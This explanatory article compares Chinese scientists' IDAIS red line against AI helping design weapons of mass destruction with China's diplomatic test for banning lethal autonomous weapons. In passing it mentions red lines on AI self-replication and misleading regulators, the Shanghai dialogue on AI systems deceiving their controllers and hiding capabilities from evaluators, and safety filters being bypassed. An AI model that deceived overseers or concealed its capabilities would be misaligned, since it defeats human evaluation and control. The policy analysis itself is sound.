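# Chinese scientists' AI red lines on weapons and China's official position on military AI

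## Two separate debates about AI and weapons

Chinese scientists and diplomats have each taken public positions on artificial intelligence (AI) and weapons. The scientists' best-known text is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Chinese and foreign researchers agreed on the statement in Beijing in March 2024. It lists red lines, meaning behaviours, capabilities or uses of AI that nobody should ever allow. Under one of them, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction".

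Diplomats have mostly worked on a different issue, weapons that attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years, chiefly in Geneva, and China has told the others that it would ban a narrowly defined subset of them. Since 2023, groups of states have also issued declarations on military AI in general. China has joined some of these and stayed out of others.

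"AI and weapons" covers at least three different questions, so a reader who compares the scientists' red lines with China's official position can easily see a contradiction or an agreement that isn't there.

### Three questions

The scientists' red line concerns AI systems that help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The system is usually a civilian product, such as a chatbot trained on scientific text, and the weapon need not contain a computer. Researchers call the extra ability that a person or group gets from an AI system "uplift". A model that works out why a user's laboratory procedure keeps failing may give much more uplift than one that only repeats a textbook. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warned in its 2025 yearbook that some civilian models could help malicious actors reach knowledge critical to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear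 weapons. *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific review by the trade body techUK, reports that three major AI companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show how much the models help.

The debate about autonomous weapons is over whether a weapon may choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Diplomats call these lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. States have no agreed definition, according to *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's latest yearbook, gives the common characterisation as weapons that,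 once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. AI is not necessary for this. UNODA counts landmines and missile defence systems among weapons with autonomous functions, along with loitering munitions, which first appeared in the 1980s and wait over an area until an operator or an onboard sensor finds a target. AI lets such weapons do more, and it can make their behaviour harder to predict. A remotely piloted drone is not in the LAWS category if its operator decides on every strike, regardless of the software it carries.

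The wording determines which weapons any future rules would cover. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 talks, India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only weapons that do all three of identify, select and engage a target. Most other states replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the scope too far. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", but most governments wanted to drop it because it might leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects.

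The debate about nuclear weapons is over whether AI may take part in a decision to use them. Here the weapon already exists and a government owns it, and the danger is that a machine launches it or misleads the people who do. In a June 2025 report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, had gone a little further in 2024, saying that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", as quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. China had made no such commitment when he spoke. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the matter in November 2024.

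Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two. A government could stop every chatbot in its territory from discussing nerve agents and still send self-targeting drones into battle, or do the reverse. It could also require human control over every nuclear launch while letting software select tanks as targets. Some cases overlap, such as a drone that sprays a chemical agent over a target it has chosen itself, but the existing ban on chemical weapons would cover that attack without any new rule on autonomy.

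The institutions are divided in a similar way. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation within the UN between the governance of military and civilian AI, and the General Assembly limited the scientific panel on AI that it established in 2025 to non-military uses. Uplift therefore belongs mainly to the debate about civilian AI safety, and autonomous weapons to the debate about military AI. Nuclear decisions are also a military matter, but they fall outside the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, which covers only conventional arms.

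### The treaties and the forums

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China uses the term in this sense in a white paper on non-proliferation circulated by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA. In the paper, the Chinese government said it favoured destroying all such weapons.

Two treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins as weapons, but the treaty has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. It also bans use and has inspectors. China is a party to both treaties. Its State Council Information Office claimed that China fully meets its obligations under them in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation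 in the New Era* (2025), a white paper published by China Daily.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The scientists' phrase "weapons of mass destruction" includes them, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states. No treaty obliges China to give up its nuclear weapons by any date.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to other weapons. According to an explainer by Anews, a Turkish news outlet, its main duties require the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about whether this is enough. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.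 The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that this makes the duties harder to fulfil and that states need new binding rules. Some governments respond that existing law is adequate and that experts should focus on clarifying how it applies.

They argue about this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention itself sets out general provisions, and its five protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol. UNODA points out that the parties once banned a weapon before anyone had used it, when they adopted the protocol on blinding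 lasers in 1995.

The parties decide by consensus, so one objector can stop a proposal that all the others support. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, observed that the word "consensus" appears in neither the rules of procedure nor the convention's provision on new protocols. That provision requires states to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch (2026) blamed years of stalemate largely on states that were "weaponizing" the practice. Defenders of consensus usually argue that a rule the major military powers have not accepted will restrain few of the weapons that matter.

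A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the CCW's detailed work on autonomous weapons since 2017. For 2024 to 2026, the treaty's parties instructed the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. At their review conference in November 2026, the parties gave the group two more years and again left that question open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

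The subject also comes up every autumn in New York, in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and international security. All UN members sit on the committee, and it votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. Neither body needs consensus, which is much of the appeal for states that have lost patience with the talks in Geneva. In 2025, however, most states still regarded the CCW as the best place for the work.

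### What a treaty, a resolution and a declaration can do

A new CCW protocol would be a treaty, legally binding only the states that join it, and parties to the convention can decline individual protocols. In July 2023, when the convention had 126 parties, UNODA counted 109 states in the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 in the one on explosive remnants of war. So even if every government in Geneva agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, China would still have to decide whether to be bound by it.

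Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The UN Charter lets the Assembly decide internal matters such as the budget, but on peace and security it can only discuss and recommend. Its votes still put each government's position on record, and the Assembly can use them to commission reports, convene meetings or open treaty negotiations for states that want to take part. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on LAWS, with 164 states in favour, that called on the CCW's parties to complete their elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but it could not make them negotiate. An abstention has no legal effect either, and readers need the state's explanation to know what it meant by abstaining.

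A political declaration is a text that governments endorse without taking on a legal duty. Diplomats sometimes call such texts "politically binding", meaning that a government that ignores one may lose credibility. Declarations need no ratification, so governments can agree on them or leave them quickly. The United States sponsored one on the military use of AI in 2023, and others have come out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The IDAIS statements have less formal standing than any of these because no government is a party to them.

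### Who speaks for whom

The scientists sign in a personal capacity, and nothing in the Beijing statement commits the Chinese government. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists the Chinese signatories with their employers: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, and people from companies such as Zhipu AI and ByteDance. The group has met five times, most recently in London in 2026. Its members there called on states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

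Some of the signatories are nevertheless close to the Chinese government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes Fu Ying as a former vice minister of foreign affairs and Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The day after the Beijing scientists agreed on their text, they presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' announcement. The meeting shows that the scientists had access to officials, but the organisers' report of a friendly reception is weak evidence of what the government intends to do.

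Meetings of this kind are called track II dialogue, which the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines as talks among non-governmental people who build relationships and develop ideas that official negotiators may later pick up. Talks that serving officials also join are usually called track 1.5. Some unofficial talks go beyond civilian AI. The Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua have run a track II dialogue on AI in national security for years, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association produced a joint statement on AI and biosecurity from a similar meeting in Beijing in November 2025.

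The Foreign Ministry speaks for the Chinese state on arms control. According to the ministry, its Department of Arms Control, under Director-General Sun Xiaobo, develops policy, organises treaty negotiations and guides the related work of Chinese missions abroad. Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament affairs, presents China's positions in Geneva. Both men delivered China's statements at the NPT review conference in 2026, and an earlier director-general, Fu Cong, did the same in the First Committee in 2019.

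The armed forces are less visible in these forums. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which would field and use any autonomous weapons, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. The Ministry of National Defence deals with foreign militaries and comments publicly, but it does not command troops. The Foreign Ministry says its arms control department works with "other departments" but does not name them, so outsiders can only guess how much the military shapes the diplomats' proposals. A speech by Shen Jian is therefore good evidence of China's official position but much weaker evidence of what the PLA is building.

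The scientists have drawn a red line against AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and the diplomats have set out what China will and will not accept in the military use of AI. This section examines whether the two positions agree, conflict, or concern different things.

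## Chinese scientists' case against AI help with weapons of mass destruction

Under the weapons red line in the statement that IDAIS issued from Beijing in March 2024, no AI system should make actors substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". The other four red lines would forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, gaining undue power, carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, and misleading designers or regulators about their ability or likelihood to cross any of the other red lines.

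### The Chinese signatories

Thirteen of the roughly two dozen signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* came from China. Three of them work at Tsinghua University: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu; and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar. Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan have all led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the research institute that co-hosted the meeting. Huang is also a professor at Peking University, where Yang Yaodong runs a laboratory on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

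Four more came from business. Zhang Peng founded and heads Zhipu AI, Li Hang leads research at ByteDance, Tian Tian runs the AI security company RealAI, and Edward Tian Suning chairs the investment firm China Broadband Capital. The organisers give no institution for the thirteenth, Fu Ying.

Fu, the former vice foreign minister, and Xue, the State Council adviser, have the closest ties to the government. Zeng has sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to the World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, Xue and Zeng among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the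 government. The association's leaders say they have official support. Carnegie finds this credible, but the exact relationship with the government is unclear. The organisers list none of the thirteen as holding a post in the armed forces or in the Foreign Ministry's arms control department.

### What the sentence covers

The verb "design" is narrow. Someone who wants a weapon must also obtain materials, build it and deliver it, and an AI system could help with any of these steps without helping to design the weapon. The reference to the two conventions partly fills this gap, because they also cover production and stockpiling, but no similar phrase covers nuclear weapons. Taken literally, the sentence would allow an AI system to help someone acquire material for a nuclear bomb as long as it did not help design the bomb, though it is hard to believe that any signatory wanted that.

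The added phrase could mean either that AI systems must not violate the conventions or that they must not help actors violate them. Only states that have joined a treaty can break it, so an AI system cannot violate either convention in a legal sense. The sensible reading is that no AI system should substantially help anyone do what the conventions forbid.

By borrowing from existing law, the signatories avoided having to define biological and chemical weapons themselves and persuade China, the United States and everyone else to accept the definition, since nearly all states already belong to both conventions. The treaties define these weapons largely by purpose, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine but not to infect an enemy. That test is harder to apply to a general AI model, which may give the same answer to a vaccine researcher and a poisoner.

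The Beijing statement does not qualify the word "actors", so it covers governments as well as terrorists and lone criminals. On a literal reading, an AI system that substantially helped a Chinese, American or French laboratory design a better nuclear warhead would cross the line. But the statement does not address existing arsenals, and the signatories may simply have chosen a general word. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists biological weapons development among the concerns it says Chinese AI systems raise. Any state that used AI for such a programme would cross the scientists' line as plainly as a terrorist group would.

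It is less clear whether a developer crosses the line by building a capable model or only when someone gets help from it. The sentence refers to a change in what people are able to do, which depends on more than the model's capability. A company might train a model that could guide a poisoner but keep it on a guarded server for a few vetted scientists, in which case hardly anyone's ability to do harm would have grown. If the company instead published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone could run a copy and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. There would then be little difference between what the model could do and what people could do with its help.

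Other passages favour the stricter reading. The signatories wanted governance that would stop "developed or deployed systems" from breaching red lines, so a system could presumably breach one before its release. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers summarised the proposal as a ban on developing systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction. A ban on the capability would be safer than a rule about access, but it would also hinder more legitimate research, because some of the knowledge that helps people make a pathogen more dangerous is also useful for making vaccines.

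### How much is "substantially"?

The word "substantially" sets a threshold relative to what people can already do. Researchers can estimate how much an AI system helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't.

In a hypothetical study, a laboratory recruits 200 volunteers with no scientific training and gives them two harmless tasks that need some of the same skills as dangerous work. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use an AI model.

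| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 5 percentage points | 2.0 |
| Easier task | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 15 percentage points | 1.25 |

Two regulators could both claim to be enforcing the Beijing sentence and still disagree about which task is a reason to stop the model. One who counted any doubling of the success rate as substantial would object to the model's help with the hard task but not the easier one, while one who required an increase of at least ten percentage points would object only to its help with the easier task.

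The laboratory would also have to allow for chance. With 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain on the hard task runs from about minus 2 to plus 12 percentage points, so the model might have had no effect or might have more than tripled the volunteers' success rate. A rule should therefore specify a numerical threshold, how sure the testers must be, and who bears the risk when they aren't sure. The Beijing signatories addressed only the last point. They put the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that a system will not cross a line, which suggests that an inconclusive test should count against release.

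The choice of comparison group can hide a large change. Suppose that people with only the internet succeed at the hard task 5 per cent of the time, and that each new model raises the rate by half, to 7.5 per cent, then 11, 17 and 25. If developers compare each model only with its predecessor, they will never see the rate double, even though people using the fourth model succeed five times as often as people with only the internet.

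### From Oxford to London

Participants in the first dialogue, held near Oxford in October 2023, warned that frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction". The warning appeared in their statement, published with CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The participants also asked governments to define red lines and immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it, but they did not name the lines. The signatories from Chinese institutions were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng Yi.

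The participants in Beijing turned the warning into a prohibition. They changed "terrorists" to "actors" to include states, and "develop" to "design", a narrower term. They also added references to the two conventions and dropped the explicit demand to shut down every copy of an offending system. They repeated the Oxford call for registration of models above a certain capability, and added that countries should lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak.

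In September 2024, the Venice participants kept the Beijing list and concentrated on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says developers of frontier systems should have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross "red lines such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". The Oxford signatories had already wanted developers to satisfy regulators in this way, but there was no list to test against then. The Venice participants also wanted an international body that could, over time, set standards for verifying what each country did at home.

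The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was about AI systems that deceive the people who control them. The organisers' summary in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* contains nothing on weapons, although the participants asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate verification. Deception still matters for the red line on weapons, because evaluators who ask a model dangerous questions learn little if the model can hide its capabilities.

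Participants returned to the subject of weapons at the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The full declaration appeared in both languages on 27 May in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, wrote about cyberattacks and biological misuse. The declaration does not use the terms "red line" or "weapons of mass destruction", and it does not mention chemical or nuclear weapons. The participants wrote that AI may in the near future put "high-consequence biological capabilities" within reach of "actors who cannot access them today". These might include the ability to design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature.

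The London participants also narrowed the group they were worried about, from the Beijing signatories' "actors" to "non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals". A footnote in the English text includes criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The footnote in the official Chinese translation instead defines non-state actors as those that act without government authorisation. Both definitions exclude a government's own weapons programme. This may make it easier for Washington and Beijing to agree on such a text, because neither has to discuss what its own laboratories do.

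The practical demands, however, became much more detailed. The participants asked developers to filter dangerous biological data out of the training data for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For models that stay on a company's servers, they wanted stronger refusals, identity checks and monitoring for misuse. They asked governments to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. They also wanted governments to build their own capacity to test whether a model gives "meaningful uplift for biological misuse" to experts as well as novices.

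The London participants also accepted that some dangerous capabilities would exist. They wrote that, until society has better defences, only validated users such as researchers at vetted institutions should have access to the most consequential biological capabilities. Under the strict reading of the Beijing sentence, nobody should build a system with these capabilities. The London rule is weaker because it would let some people use one, but developers could apply it to models they already have.

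### The signatories' reasons

Biological weapons are the scientists' strongest case. Until recently, a person needed years of training, or colleagues who had it, to do dangerous work with pathogens. The London participants argue that AI lets more people cause harm and increases the harm they can cause. Yao and Zeng had endorsed the same argument in NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, along with Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University's biosafety centre and Brian Tse, head of the consultancy Concordia AI. They warn that an AI system could give a malicious person the missing knowledge and help them troubleshoot, while specialised biological tools might let an expert design something worse than nature has produced.

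The signatories of the NTI statement also raise a less discussed risk, that AI could weaken defences against biological weapons. For example, it could help an attacker get past DNA screening, avoid outbreak detection systems or make a pathogen resistant to treatment. They argue that if defences looked weak, biological weapons might seem more useful to those who had dismissed them.

There is strong evidence that AI systems have extensive knowledge of dangerous biology, but much weaker evidence that they would enable an untrained person to carry out an attack. The Tsinghua University text of the London declaration claims that in two years frontier systems went from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. It also cites controlled studies in which the systems gave substantially more help with virology protocols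 than internet access alone. These are mostly tests of written answers. The signatories were more careful about physical laboratory work, writing only that as of mid-2025 AI could assist non-experts "in some steps". A person who can complete some of the steps may still fail at the rest. The NTI signatories concede that it is "not trivial" to build a virus from an AI-generated design, although they expect the obstacles to keep shrinking.

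Despite this gap, the scientists argue that waiting for proof would be reckless because present safeguards are poor. At the first dialogue they wrote that users could easily bypass developers' safety filters, and by 2026 they called safeguards "fragile and routinely bypassed", especially for open-weight models. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a release based on a test that understated the risk cannot be undone. This argument is especially uncomfortable for Chinese companies, because several of them, including Zhipu AI, publish the weights of leading models.

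They also appeal to the interest that rival states share. Pathogens can cross borders, and an AI-enabled disaster in one country could turn the public against AI worldwide, as the Chernobyl accident did with nuclear power. A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University contains a similar argument. Its author worries that small groups or even individuals could gain capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories, and concludes that neither China nor the United States would benefit. The London signatories' figures for the stakes are less convincing. The English declaration has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", whereas the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, with no estimate to support either.

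Western developers have come to much the same view of biological weapons. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create such weapons, as Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reported.

The best-known Chinese signatories tend to talk about dangers other than weapons when they speak for themselves. After the Oxford meeting, CHAI quoted Zhang Ya-Qin calling for heavy investment in safety research and Yao calling for global cooperation, but neither mentioned weapons. Zeng Yi's most vivid warnings are about loss of control. In a 2024 interview he predicted that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants", according to a collection by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence and has an interest in finding Chinese allies. Zeng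 and Xue Lan spoke on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026 at an event that Tsinghua University (2026) described as a joint warning about existential risks. Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and Xue complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented.

Zeng came closer to the subject in March 2026, when he signed a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026). The signatories wrote that biological, chemical and nuclear risks could have catastrophic consequences, and in the same paragraph criticised armed forces for putting commercial AI into weapons too early. He has also endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Still, Chinese scientists mainly make their case about weapons of mass destruction collectively, in texts they negotiated with foreigners. Such texts make it difficult to tell which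 scientists care most about weapons and which accepted that line as part of a package about uncontrollable AI.

### Is the line too vague to use?

Futurism, a technology news site, found the Venice statement "relatively vague on what these exact risks are" and on how they might arise. The Beijing sentence is also vague. As the uplift example shows, two honest evaluators could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had crossed the red line.

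A defender could reply that agreements often begin with a principle. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans holdings that lack a peaceful justification, without listing forbidden quantities. The Beijing signatories knew their red lines were not yet usable, because they asked for methods to "operationalize" them before any system came close to crossing one. They also named acceptable kinds of proof, such as rigorous tests and quantitative guarantees.

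Two years later, though, the London participants still gave no figure for biology. They replaced "substantially" with "meaningful", which is no more precise, and proposed tiers of oversight like those that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, without saying where each tier should begin. There may be good reasons for this. Capabilities change quickly, attackers could use a published threshold to identify which models are worth having, and national testing bodies would need to agree on the experiments first. But a company that wanted to comply with the weapons red line today would have to choose its own threshold. The red line states what to prevent, but regulators could not enforce it as written.

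### Whom do the signatories represent?

Formally, the scientists represent themselves, and the signatories of the NTI statement noted that the affiliations beside their names "do not imply institutional endorsement". Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* nonetheless treated the attendance of Chinese officials at the Beijing meeting as a sign of tacit government support. The participants at Shanghai also presented their statement to senior officials. The authorities probably did not object to these meetings, since they could have stopped them. CNAS points out that the Chinese party-state does not tolerate independent centres of power. If that is right, prominent scientists would be unlikely to keep signing statements that the leadership disliked, but they would also have little means of holding the state to what they had signed.

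The signatories signed as individuals, but that is a weaker excuse for those who run companies. Zhang Peng can't bind the Chinese government, but he has considerable influence over what Zhipu AI releases. The Beijing statement doesn't commit any signatory's employer to a test or a threshold. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. It also describes regulators as focused mainly on information security and political content. However, a standards body included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in a risk framework in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

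The group is also small. About 25 people from Chinese institutions signed at least one statement across the first four meetings, by a count of the IDAIS lists. Only 17 signed in Beijing or Venice, where the text contained the weapons line or referred to it. The other eight signed only in Shanghai, where the statement was about deception. They broadened the group a little, adding two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. But most signatories still come from a few elite universities, institutes and companies in Beijing and Shanghai. The Carnegie Endowment likewise says that Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group.

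Concern about AI and biological weapons extends beyond this group. In NTI's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, whose members work on treaties rather than machine learning, described the misuse of biology by non-state actors as a challenge that "no country can manage alone". At a session CnAISDA hosted at the 2025 World AI Conference, the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

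There is some sign of this concern in Chinese research too. Concordia AI's review of technical work in China found that researchers who evaluate models were paying more attention to chemical and biological misuse, after earlier concentrating on toxic language, bias and content security. Its *AI Safety in China #23* reports Chinese papers on safer AI models for designing proteins. Concordia's founder signed both the Shanghai and NTI statements, so the consultancy is not a neutral observer, but others can check the papers.

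All of this evidence is indirect. A growing number of papers shows that some Chinese researchers take the problem seriously enough to work on it, and a conference speech shows that a senior figure can raise it in public. Neither shows what share of China's AI researchers would support the Beijing sentence. Measuring that would require a survey asking a broad sample of them about the sentence, including people who build models and have never attended a safety meeting, with separate questions about AI help for terrorists and for states.

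## China's test for banning autonomous weapons

In papers for the CCW, the most detailed of them from 2022, the Chinese government listed five traits and proposed banning autonomous weapons that have all five. The list dates from 2018 and its wording has barely changed, but China first used it to define autonomous weapons in general and later only to identify the worst of them.

### How the position developed

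The earliest paper, China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), was also the most critical of autonomous weapons. The delegation doubted that such a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, wrote that it could not make proportionate decisions, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable for its use. The delegation considered national reviews of new weapons inadequate because every state conducts them differently and the results have no legal force. It therefore supported a "legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to the one on blinding lasers.

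China did not define these weapons in its 2016 paper. It wanted states to agree first on a definition that strictly described the human role. China dismissed "meaningful human control", a phrase many governments and campaigners favour, as vague. It also mentioned, as a military advantage, that machines could go where nuclear, biological or chemical weapons threatened soldiers.

China offered its own definition in a position paper released shortly before the end of the April 2018 expert meeting in Geneva. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the definition's five traits and points out that China had left out its earlier support for a protocol and asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate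 a protocol after all, to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, added China to its list of countries that wanted a ban, bringing the total to 26. The campaign also asked the Chinese delegation what the ban would cover. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), the delegation answered that China supported a ban on use, but not on development or production. The campaign put an asterisk beside China's name on the list.

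Kania also reports that the ban was "limited to use only", but she cites the campaign, so both accounts come from the same source. The account is still credible, because the campaign had an interest in presenting China as a full supporter but published the qualification anyway. It also fits the 2016 paper, which concerned use, and the 2018 paper, in which China objected to anything that might "impede the development of AI technology". China's 2018 call for a ban therefore covered only use. Under such a ban, a state could lawfully design, build and stockpile the weapons, and other governments might have no breach to detect until a war began. The Biological Weapons Convention, to which the scientists' red line refers, also prohibits development, production and stockpiling.

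China's next paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), was about military AI in general. Ambassador Li Song presented it at the CCW's review conference in December 2021 and called on great powers in particular to show restraint, the South China Morning Post reported in *Time to set global rules for AI warfare, China tells UN weapons*. In the paper, China asked states to keep weapons under human control, to treat humans as ultimately responsible, and to regulate military AI in tiers. It did not propose a ban or mention the five traits.

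China proposed a ban again the following summer in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022; UN document CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6). The paper divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. China described the unacceptable class using the five traits from 2018 and drew on the conditions in its 2021 paper for the acceptable class.

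Under China's 2018 definition, a weapon that lacked any one of the listed traits was not a lethal autonomous weapon, so there was nothing to regulate. In 2022, China was willing to discuss such weapons as autonomous weapons that could come under some kind of rules, but it had not widened the ban to include them.

The 2022 text leaves unclear whether the ban would still cover only use. China wrote of a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", which could cover developing them, and separately asked states for "self-restraint" in research and development. But it again named as its model the protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids states to use or transfer those weapons but not to develop or produce them. A protocol that followed this model closely would not ban developing or producing autonomous weapons either.

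Later documents are more general. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, mostly concerns civilian AI. Part IV of the November 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office cites the initiative and the 2021 paper as a call for all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. The white paper's own section on military AI demands that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". Preventing unauthorized actions has as much to do with military discipline as with protecting civilians. The section does not mention the five traits or a ban.

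China's *Working paper* (2025), which it submitted to the CCW's parties in the same month, doesn't either. China mentioned its 2021 paper there but not its 2022 paper, and called for a balance between military security needs and humanitarian concerns. These omissions don't show that China withdrew the test, because both documents cover much besides autonomous weapons. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), found that the test stayed the same in China's contributions to the expert group through 2025.

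### The five traits

China defined the first trait, lethality, as a "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". A reconnaissance drone lacks this trait no matter how independently it flies, and so does any weapon whose charge is too weak to kill. China argued that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons and that discussions beyond lethality would depart from the convention's purpose.

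The second trait, autonomy, means "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". If a task begins with a commander's order, no weapon has this trait, because someone always gives the order. But elsewhere in the paper China described missions as "assigned by human beings", which suggests that the task begins after the assignment. Even then, a weapon arguably lacks the trait if a person intervenes once during the task.

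China called the third trait "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the operation once it has started. It did not say whether a timer counts as a means of termination. A munition that destroys itself after thirty minutes ends its operation, but no person can end it sooner.

The fourth trait, indiscriminate killing, means that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Read literally, this covers only weapons that make no distinction at all. A drone whose software looks for tanks but mistakes every third bus for one would lack the trait, because it does not attack regardless of targets. It would still endanger civilians, and any commander who knew of the fault and used the drone near a road would probably break humanitarian law.

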